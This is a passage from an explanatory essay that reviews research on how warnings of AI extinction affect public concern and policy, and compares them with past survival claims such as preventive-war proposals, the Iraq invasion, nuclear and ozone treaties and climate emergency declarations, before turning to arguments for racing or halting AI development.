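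| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. After they adjusted for this, only the increase of 0.18 was clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42, the one sign of distraction, narrowly missed the usual standard (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. So reading about extinction probably leaves people about as worried about present harms as before. Participants also still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

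However, respondents could rate both dangers as highly as they liked, whereas parliaments have limited time, and foundations limited money, to divide between problems such as extinction and deepfakes. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

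### Lawmakers and money

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals, but does not show how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that warnings of extinction have distracted European lawmakers. Tobacco companies resisted regulation by asking for more research into harms they were already causing, and Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies resist it by talking about harms that have not happened yet. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the companies' warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules they had designed in the United States.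 By his account, within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

The order of events fits this argument, but it also fits others. If the Commission feared falling behind American companies, it had a reason to weaken the law whether or not anyone mentioned extinction.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Two days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that same week, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness.

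These cases cannot settle the question, because nobody knows what governments and foundations would have done without the warnings. Comparing budgets or committee hours before and after 2023 would not settle it either, because AI was improving quickly and giving people new reasons to pay attention to all its dangers.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Some campaigners who believe AI could cause extinction think extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They asked which messages would make respondents most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

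The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. On average, a person therefore saw each message about three times:

15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3

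Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth out of six.

This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. One theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act, and the researchers did not check whether anyone signed a petition afterwards. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can pull down a theme's average, and mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist.

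Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. The last explanation seems the most promising, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well even though they also bring death to mind. The researchers make a related point about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they believe changed public opinion. People at the time had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

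Popular messages do not always lead to political action either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. People can also agree with a warning without giving it priority. In a July 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But when Trippenbach's organisation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in 2025, respondents ranked AI below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change in importance.

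### An evening at Harvard

An hour of argument may persuade people who would ignore a slogan. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. Soares also took questions from the audience.

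Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at the start and end of a public event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

Most people's views changed less than this suggests. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 moved up and six moved down. The median could jump by 20 points when only a few people moved up, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent and 60 to 80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

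People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most often. Of the 15 who had previously heard or read only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book whose title says that everyone will die. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey, although that survey did not ask people to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Comparing each person's answers before and after the talk accounts for this high starting point, but not for the possibility that people who attend such an event are unusually open to its argument. If the same talk would persuade curious people and irritate everyone else, a survey of attendees would show only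 the persuasion.

About 180 people attended, so roughly half did not complete both surveys, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Some who completed both may have felt they ought to give a higher figure after hearing the case for it, even though the survey was anonymous. There was also no comparison group. A stronger test would survey a representative sample, invite a random half to attend, and survey everyone again a month later.

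### When people think extinction is uniquely bad

People can accept that extinction is likely without thinking it much worse than other disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people, from the British and American public and British students, to compare three outcomes adapted from Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone.

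Participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not share Parfit's view that it is uniquely bad. They saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying than between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying. More people agreed with Parfit when the researchers asked about an animal species instead of humans, described an extinction that caused less direct harm, or told them to consider the long-term consequences. People also found extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

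Schubert and colleagues conclude that people thinking about extinction usually focus on the immediate death and suffering rather than on everything that might have come later. This may help explain why participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms. But the 1-to-10 scale also left them little room to say that one disaster is millions of times worse than another.

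A speaker who describes in detail how everyone would die may therefore keep listeners thinking about the deaths rather than the future generations central to Nick Bostrom's argument. To persuade listeners of that argument, a speaker has to tell them about the future that would be lost.

In five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing human extinction (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*; findings taken from an accepted version titled *Beliefs about the end of humanity*). The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. In an earlier draft (Coleman, Caviola and others, 2023), people thought the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before preventing extinction became the highest priority.

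Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 10 per cent could therefore be much more worried than the typical American and still put something else first. A threshold of 30 per cent seems high for a loss of this size, but a society can spend much more on preventing extinction without making it the top priority.

### Whether alarm discourages people

Campaigners and newspapers began to replace "climate change" with "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", hoping to make people act. To test the three terms, Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed more than 2,300 people invented tweets that seemed to come from the Associated Press, each with a headline, a picture and the start of a story. The stories were about damage such as wildfires, action such as states' climate plans, or both.

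The choice of term made no difference to people's fear or hope, their belief that collective action could help, their support for climate policies or their intention to take political action. But "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and newsworthy. The subject of the story mattered more. Stories about damage left people more afraid, less hopeful and less confident that action would help than stories about what people were doing in response.

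A larger experiment, *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, tested five terms on 5,137 Americans. According to the researchers' summary for USC Schaeffer, the stronger terms did not increase people's sense of urgency, support for climate policies or willingness to act, and "climate change" and "global warming" sometimes did better. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly.

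Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a gloomy message about the consequences of climate change, designed to cause negative emotions. People who received it were 12.1 per cent more willing than a control group to share climate information on social media, the largest gain from any of the 11 methods.

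The researchers also measured effort. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each page they finished paid for a real tree. None of the methods led people to plant more trees than the control group did, and the gloomy message led them to plant fewer.

The gloomy message may have reduced tree planting by making people feel helpless. But the methods that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, so some participants may have just wanted to finish the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues allowed for the time each method took, some of the reductions remained. Writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised support for climate policy more than any other method did, but it also reduced planting, so gloom was not the only cause.

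Alarm sometimes persuades people to donate to charity. In *Affective Framing of Environmental News Headlines Influences Engagement, Donations, and Memory*, Sinclair and colleagues rewrote environmental headlines to stress either a crisis or an opportunity. In two experiments, both versions made people more willing to read and share the news than the original headlines. The crisis headlines had the stronger immediate effect, increasing sharing and real donations to charity. But they also made people worse at remembering the less central details of a story, while the opportunity headlines improved memory of the news.

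If extinction warnings affect memory in the same way, people may remember that AI could kill everyone but forget how likely the speaker thought it was, or what she wanted done about it. In a third study, Sinclair and colleagues used a computer to classify more than 25,000 real headlines on social media. Headlines with either kind of framing got more likes, reposts and replies, though this does not show that the framing caused them.

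### Why the results differ

The crisis headlines raised donations while the gloomy climate message reduced tree planting, perhaps because donating takes less effort. Someone upset by a headline can give money at once and feel that they have done something. To get trees planted, participants had to search through pages of numbers, and the feeling may have faded before they finished. Sharing a post takes even less effort than donating. Political framing in general also affects attitudes more than behaviour. So 40 million views of a warning are evidence that people will look at it and share it, but not that they will write to a politician.

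The effect of a warning also depends on what the audience already believes. In the 63-country study, the gloomy message made even climate sceptics more willing to share information, but it reduced support for climate policies among people who doubted or only half believed in climate change. A warning about AI could likewise persuade newcomers at a public lecture and put off people who think the idea is science fiction. An average over both groups might show no effect. Experts are not good at predicting such results. When Vlasceanu and colleagues asked academics to forecast how each method would affect tree planting in the United States, the forecasts were no better than assuming that no method would have any effect.

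The length of exposure also differs. In most of these experiments, participants read a few tweets or headlines, whereas the Harvard audience listened for an hour and people who follow the news may hear warnings for years. Repetition might make a warning less effective. Grist reports that "climate emergency" was 76 times more common in 2021 than in 2018, and Feldman suggested that people may have stopped noticing it. But Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) notes that Feldman and Hart thought long exposure could either increase support for action or lead to disengagement, and that they did not measure which.

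A warning that sets a deadline can lose credibility once the date passes, an effect no short experiment can detect. People expect an emergency to end, as the New Statesman (2021) observed, and the disaster they thought they had been promised may not come. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. If this has not happened by 2031, people who remember "could" as "will" may not listen to the next warning, even if the danger has grown.

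## What governments have done when survival was said to be at stake

Experiments can test how people respond to a headline or an invented candidate, but not what a government does when its leaders believe that the country, or humanity, may not survive. In one historical case, leaders justified a war by citing a danger that did not exist. In others, frightened governments decided against an attack, signed a treaty, or declared an emergency and carried on much as before. In each case, the claim about survival may have caused what the government did, or the government may have had other reasons for doing it.

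### Russell's ultimatum

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some people who dreaded a nuclear war wanted the country to use this advantage before the Soviet Union caught up. One of them was Bertrand Russell, who later signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. He believed that only a world government in control of the major weapons could prevent such a war, and that Soviet leaders were the main obstacle to creating one.

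Scholars still dispute what Russell proposed. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes an unconditional call to attack from a call for the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepts international control of atomic energy. Someone who recommends the threat but expects the Soviets to refuse is recommending a policy that he thinks will lead to war.

Perkins finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly recommended threatening the Soviet Union with war and thought the threat would work. In December 1947 he imagined a powerful alliance telling the Soviet Union to join it or face war. He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce", and if it did not, he thought the world might survive a war fought soon. He became less hopeful in 1948, after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. That May he wrote to Walter Marseille that communism "must be wiped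 out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Perkins knows of no other statement, public or private, in which Russell recommended the threat while expecting it to fail.

In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz defends Russell more fully, arguing that he wanted to threaten war in order to prevent it. Russell thought that yielding to Stalin would encourage him, just as appeasement had encouraged Hitler in the 1930s. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government and feared the same arms race, but he proposed to invite the Russians, start without them if they refused, and keep trying to bring them in. The two men agreed about what was at stake but disagreed about how Soviet leaders would behave and how bad an enemy had to be before war was justified.

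Making the threat conditional reduces the chance of war only if the other side is likely to give in. Russell said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He also tended to leave out possible outcomes. Answering questions at Westminster School in London in November 1948, he said that if Soviet policy did not change, the West could fight before Russia had the bomb, fight a far more destructive war afterwards, or submit. Perkins thinks Russell underestimated the chance of a fourth outcome, peaceful coexistence, at least in the letter to Marseille.

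Russell later gave conflicting accounts of what he had advocated. In 1951 he wrote that he had once hoped threats might persuade the Russians to accept international control. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter in 1954, and in 1959 Russell told a BBC interviewer that the story was "entirely true" and that he did not repent. In his autobiography he explained his earlier denial by saying that he had forgotten.

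Perkins considers the early denials narrowly accurate, because Russell had never called for an unconditional attack. But he doubts that Russell forgot a policy he had acknowledged in print in 1951. He suspects that Russell forgot only the letter, and afterwards described it as milder than it was to protect his standing in the peace movement. Blitz thinks Russell was honestly confused and did not attempt a cover-up.

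### Why the United States did not attack

Some people with much more influence over American policy also favoured striking first. The mathematician John von Neumann had helped develop the atomic bomb and was a leading adviser to the Air Force. *Passing of a Great Mind*, Blair's (1957) obituary of him for *Life* magazine, quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blair gives no source for the remark, so the wording is uncertain, but he describes von Neumann as one of the few scientists who advocated preventive war.

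Many officers reached a similar view from the theory of air power. They believed that no defence could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy the bombers on the ground. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how they presented this as self-defence. Major General Orvil Anderson, who became head of the Air War College, was the main author of a report arguing that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy you. In 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini advised the government to revise its idea of aggression and be ready to attack first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to President Truman with the relevant paragraphs marked and noted that the decision was political.

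In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to accept even "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Orvil Anderson, an Air Force general, soon made a similar argument to a newspaper reporter. "I don't advocate preventive war, I advocate the shedding of illusions," he said, according to Time's *Armed Forces the Five Nests*. He offered to break up Russia's five atomic "nests" within a week if ordered to. He also thought he could explain to Christ that he "had saved civilization", as quoted in History News Network's *Quote of the Day* (2006). The Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

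Anderson had described the danger and the attack, but not what would happen next. Time's *Background For War* covered some of this. Bombers might destroy the factories, but they were very unlikely to find the bombs that Russia had already made and hidden, probably 10 to 60 of them. Meanwhile the Soviet army could occupy Western Europe, which would be worth more to Moscow than everything the Americans could destroy. Military planners also had doubts. Gentile cites a 1949 study of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities, which estimated that it would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight.

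In a broadcast about Korea on 1 September 1950, Truman said that "the free way of life" was at stake (Truman Library, 1950). He used this claim to justify plans to increase the armed forces from about 1.5 million people to nearly 3 million, and warned of restrictions on the economy. But he rejected preventive war, which Anderson thought the stakes required, calling it "the weapon of dictators".

His advisers had considered the alternatives in secret that spring. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* lists four possible courses (current policy, isolation, war, and a faster build-up of strength) and recommends the last. It states that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force an agreement. Russell had recommended something close to such a threat.

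Preventive war tempted American leaders again as Soviet power grew. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote privately to his secretary of state, wondering whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. In December 1954 planners at the National Security Council (1954) drafted a new policy. They called the Soviet challenge a greater peril than any the country had faced, and expected that a total war would soon threaten the survival of Western civilisation. They saw no way to stop Soviet nuclear forces from growing except agreement or large-scale military action. Even so, they wrote that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war". In one passage, still in brackets, they warned that if Soviet leaders thought America was bent on war, they might feel they had to start one themselves. In a later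 report the Council again called preventive war unacceptable to the United States and its main allies.

Gentile attributes the decision not to attack partly to an American ideal of never striking first, and partly to uncertainty about what would justify an attack. He also warns that policy was not peaceful. War planners from 1945 to 1950 aimed to win a total war through a rapid atomic offensive, and Gentile thinks Truman later exaggerated how far the aim had been to deter one. The government also had practical reasons for restraint, because it needed allies who would have suffered most from a Soviet advance. An attack in 1950 would have broken a moral rule and would probably have failed, so the decision does not show which consideration mattered more.

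### Iraq and the one per cent doctrine

In 2002 an American government again argued for attacking a country before it could acquire nuclear weapons, and this time it did attack, invading Iraq in March 2003. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, told CNN that there would always be some uncertainty about how quickly Saddam Hussein could get such a weapon, and added: "But we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." Bush used the same image in a speech on 7 October, and within days Congress authorised him to use force.

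The argument frames the situation as an emergency without anyone having to say how likely a nuclear explosion is. If the first conclusive evidence will be an explosion, people who ask for more evidence seem to be asking for the explosion.

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind traces this way of thinking to a briefing in November 2001 about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had been in contact with al-Qaeda. By his account, Vice-President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance they were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind believes the same rule guided the decision to invade Iraq. But Cheney's remark was not about Iraq, and in public he claimed far more than a 1 per cent chance. In August 2002 he said there was no doubt that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.

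The rule goes wrong even if every fact behind it is right. Suppose that a nuclear bomb in an American city would kill a million people, and that an invasion would remove the danger completely. The project Iraq Body Count had recorded more than 110,000 violent civilian deaths in Iraq ten years after the invasion. Taking that as the cost in lives:

If the bomb is certain: 1,000,000 lives saved, 110,000 lost

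If the chance is 1 per cent: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 lives saved, 110,000 lost

Treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty multiplies the estimated benefit of the war by a hundred without changing the estimated harm. On these figures, the chance of the bomb would have to be above 11 per cent for the invasion to save more lives than it took, not counting soldiers. A 1 per cent chance of losing a million people still justifies measures such as inspections, better intelligence and money to guard nuclear material, which cost far less than a war.

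Officials who imagined the worst about Iraq's weapons tended to be optimistic about the war, though nobody in 2002 could have known how many people would die. When Lawrence Lindsey, a White House economic adviser, suggested that the war might cost $100 billion to $200 billion, colleagues dismissed the estimate as too high. By 2014 Congress had approved around $800 billion for it.

The invasion could also have made an attack more likely. In October 2002 CIA director George Tenet wrote to the Senate that Saddam Hussein seemed for the time being to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably become much less restrained if he decided he could no longer deter an American invasion. Inspections were an alternative to invading. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November, and on 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency,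 reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began within two weeks. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

The Iraq war had other causes besides the fear of a nuclear attack. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, and the attacks of September 2001 had made Bush more willing to use force. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was the one reason for war they could all agree on. That suggests the weapons claim mattered most for winning the consent of people who would have rejected the other reasons, much as securitization theory predicts.

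Anderson's case for bombing Russia and the mushroom-cloud argument for invading Iraq both used a future nuclear attack to justify striking first. The Soviet Union could have retaliated with atomic bombs and occupied Western Europe, whereas Iraq could do little to the United States. Governments may act on such arguments more readily when a mistake would mostly harm foreigners, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

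### Treaties written in fear

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. His officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together. Under his successor, Lyndon Johnson, they decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

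Fear that nuclear weapons would spread also produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its preamble begins with "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, and everyone could share in peaceful nuclear technology. A member can still claim that its survival is at stake and leave if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but it must first explain those events publicly and give three months' notice.

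North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since nuclear weapons are expensive and many countries could rely on American or Soviet protection. The two superpowers also had a selfish interest in keeping the bomb from other countries, and critics have long complained that they asked more of others than of themselves.

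The Montreal Protocol dealt with a slower danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the hole.

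At first, governments promised only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but they included a procedure for changing the limits as the science improved. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996. Poorer countries received money and more time, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out of the treaty. Governments have since phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled substances. Scientists expect the ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

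The Montreal Protocol was a cheap precaution against a large loss, so it made sense even before anyone knew the probability accurately. American officials estimated that the benefits to their country, mostly from preventing skin cancer, would be more than a hundred times the costs. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Governments generally did not claim that humanity would die out. The protocol is good evidence that governments can act on an alarming forecast through ordinary diplomacy, but weaker evidence that they would do so if the remedy were expensive and powerful industries stood to lose.

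### What climate emergency declarations changed

Climate change is closer to that harder case, and governments have often responded by declaring an emergency. McHugh, Lemos and Morrison's *Risk?*, a 2021 review of research on crises and emergencies, reports that 1,488 jurisdictions in 30 countries had done so by May 2020. Maloy's *Beyond Crisis and Emergency* gives a later total of more than two thousand.

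Britain's legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 came into force eight weeks after the House of Commons declared a climate emergency in May 2019. The declaration may have made the target easier to pass, but the process was already well under way. In October 2018, ministers had asked their climate advisers to study such a target, and the advisers published their recommendation the day after the Commons vote.

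In Canada, the House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019. The next day the government approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline, which it owned. Together, the two decisions show that declaring an emergency commits a government to little. Neither fairly represents the government's whole policy, because it had also introduced a national charge on carbon fuels that April.

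McHugh and colleagues explain such differences by what politicians think they stand to gain or lose. They describe four pathways:

| How politicians see the situation | What they tend to do |
|---|---|
| There is no emergency | Leave policy as it is |
| There is a future risk but no emergency now | Seek measures against the risk, perhaps with support from several parties |
| The emergency threatens their position or preferred policies | Deflect blame and offer "placebo policy" |
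| The emergency is an opportunity | Blame existing arrangements and press for "treatment policy" |

An emergency can encourage governments to adopt placebo policies, which mainly show that they are doing something, instead of treatment policies, which address the causes of a problem. Emergencies raise the pressure to act at once, and a symbolic measure is usually the quickest one available. McHugh and colleagues give the example of more than 1,000 American municipalities that promised to cut emissions, with few ways for anyone to check whether they did. In Australia, governments responded to coral bleaching mostly by trying to restore the reefs and help them adapt, and made little effort to limit the warming that caused it.

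A review by James Patterson and colleagues, also from 2021, finds that most political effects of an emergency frame can be helpful or harmful. Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies* summarises it. School strikes drew new attention to the climate, but people who hear about several emergencies at once may feel overwhelmed and do nothing. Activists may gain a platform, but so may their opponents if the issue becomes more polarised. Governments may decide faster, but they may also restrict people's rights, treat only the symptoms, or lose the chance to work out what is politically feasible. People who see a problem as an emergency may want to get back to normal when it calls for lasting change. Patterson and colleagues think the risks are probably much smaller in robust democracies than in polarised or authoritarian countries.

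The geographer Mike Hulme and several colleagues objected to climate deadlines in 2019, arguing that it is dangerous to describe climate change as a closing window of time with catastrophe beyond it. A missed deadline can discredit the warning or persuade people that it is too late to act. Hulme also fears that focusing on a single overriding emergency will push aside other goals that matter to human welfare, such as reducing poverty.

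Maloy adds that most effects of the carbon dioxide emitted today will appear after a couple of decades and then continue for generations. He quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who compared climate change to "a slope we slide down" rather than a cliff. He defines an emergency as a danger near its beginning, when someone has to stop the immediate harm, and a crisis as a danger near its turning point. Climate change fits neither definition, so he proposes calling it an "epic".

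Deadlines are still useful because voters can check in 2030 whether a government has kept a promise to cut emissions by that year, while a promise to cut them as soon as possible gives voters no date to check. Hulme's objection is strongest when speakers present a target date like this as a point of no return.

Governments that are keen to cut emissions are more likely to declare a climate emergency, so researchers have to allow for that when they measure whether declarations reduce emissions. Suppose that councils with a declaration cut their emissions by 4 per cent a year and councils without one cut theirs by 3 per cent. If both groups were already cutting at those rates beforehand, the declarations did not cause the difference of one percentage point. A fair test would compare how each group's rate changed, and would also count what councils stopped doing to make room for climate work.

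### Whether an emergency can make authoritarian power legitimate

The political theorist Ross Mittiga argued in a 2022 article, "Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change", that a serious enough climate emergency could justify authoritarian government. He says a government's legitimacy depends both on keeping its people safe and on respecting democracy and rights. In normal times a government can do both. When it can't, he thinks safety comes first, because people who are not safe can't make much use of their other rights. He points out that many people accepted severe limits on movement and assembly during the Covid pandemic, and that climate change may threaten more lives. He concludes that governments should act early, before only authoritarian measures would be adequate.

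His argument holds only if authoritarian measures are necessary, which requires them to work better than democratic ones. It is doubtful that they do, because a government that silences critics loses people who would tell it that its policy is failing, and an unelected ruler can favour oil producers as easily as wind farms.

Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. McHugh and colleagues cite research finding that Congress lost power to the president after the attacks of September 2001 and again after the 2008 financial crisis. They also cite a study of British purchases of medical equipment during the pandemic, when the government bypassed open tendering and Parliament exercised little scrutiny. Given Maloy's account of timing, this risk is greater for climate change. Officials could lift pandemic restrictions once people had vaccines, but a government that took special powers until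 the climate was stable might keep them for generations.

Mittiga could fairly reply that an elected government also loses legitimacy if it fails to protect its people. But that justifies particular measures shown to protect them, with courts and legislatures able to check whether they do. So far, the declarations have resulted in too little action much more often than in governments taking too much power.

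### Remembered disasters and forgotten warnings

All these cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often claims about survival do harm. People remember wars that began with a false alarm, but have less reason to remember a frightened official whose proposal never got past a committee. They also remember warnings that leaders ignored, above all those about Hitler, and these memories can contribute to the next alarm. Both Russell and Truman cited the appeasement of the 1930s as a reason for firmness towards Stalin.

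Suppose that officials claim on 100 occasions that survival is at stake. On 10 of them the government takes extreme measures, and 8 of these end in disaster. On another 10 it ignores the warning, and 5 disasters follow. On the remaining 80 it takes moderate steps, and nothing memorable happens. A historian who collects the famous disasters finds 13, and alarm caused 8 of them:

Share of remembered disasters caused by alarm: 8/13 = 62 per cent

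Share of all claims that led to such a disaster: 8/100 = 8 per cent

Share of extreme measures that ended in disaster: 8/10 = 80 per cent

In these invented figures, claims that survival is at stake are seldom disastrous, but extreme measures usually are. Someone deciding whether to issue a warning needs the second percentage, and a parliament deciding whether to grant emergency powers needs the third, but the list of famous disasters doesn't provide either.

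To estimate the real figures, researchers would first have to define what counts as a claim about survival, then collect every example from a fixed period in sources such as parliamentary debates and cabinet papers. They would need to include proposals that failed, like the one for preventive war, and record how likely the speaker thought the loss was and which alternatives were available. People judging whether a decision was reasonable should see only the evidence officials had at the time, because anyone who knows that Iraq had no nuclear programme will find the invasion easier to condemn. The researchers would also need to compare these decisions with similar ones where less was at stake, since governments sometimes overreact to small dangers too.

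Even this sample would have gaps. Historians can study the American debate about preventive war because the government eventually released its papers, but more secretive states may have had similar debates that outsiders don't know about. Successful precautions are also hard to tell from unnecessary ones, since in both cases the disaster doesn't happen. Scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer and watch it slow down, but nobody can measure how many nuclear wars the Non-Proliferation Treaty has prevented, if any.

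## How the same stakes are used to argue for racing and for stopping in AI

American officials who feared nuclear war in 1950 disagreed about whether to attack first. People who think advanced AI could decide humanity's future disagree even more widely about what to do. Some want their own company or country to build it first, while some want a treaty to stop everyone from building it. Others want the leading developers to slow down together, or to keep the strongest models to themselves.

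The same people sometimes draw more than one of these conclusions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say they believe AI should empower people and leave them in charge. They call this belief "the reason to keep building AI" and also their reason for wanting to limit superintelligence. The two conclusions are compatible, but the belief alone doesn't settle where the limits should be.

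### Building first

The case for building first is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so it matters who does. Jacob Coxon described his colleagues at Anthropic as reasoning this way. Samuel Marks, who still works there, said that companies keep building out of both commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic exists because he thinks it can "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without the company. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic tries to show that careful development benefits a company, so that rivals will copy it. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more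 interested in that practice. A leading company has more of this influence, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

When the argument is about countries, the less responsible rival is usually China. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) predicts that AI "will likely become the most powerful and strategic technology in history" and calls for strong export controls to preserve the American lead. Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June that the Trump administration was right that America "must win the AI race with China". Anthropic, discussing where the two countries might stand in 2028, writes that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI.

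These arguments are mainly about who will hold power, not whether humanity will survive. An American victory is worth a great deal to someone who fears a world run by the Chinese Communist Party, but nothing to someone who thinks any superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers. The two may agree that everything is at stake but disagree about what could go wrong.

### Stopping, or slowing down together

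Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty to halt the development of more capable AI. Campaigners for such a treaty accept that people would lose some useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments might abuse the powers they gained, but they think racing is more dangerous.

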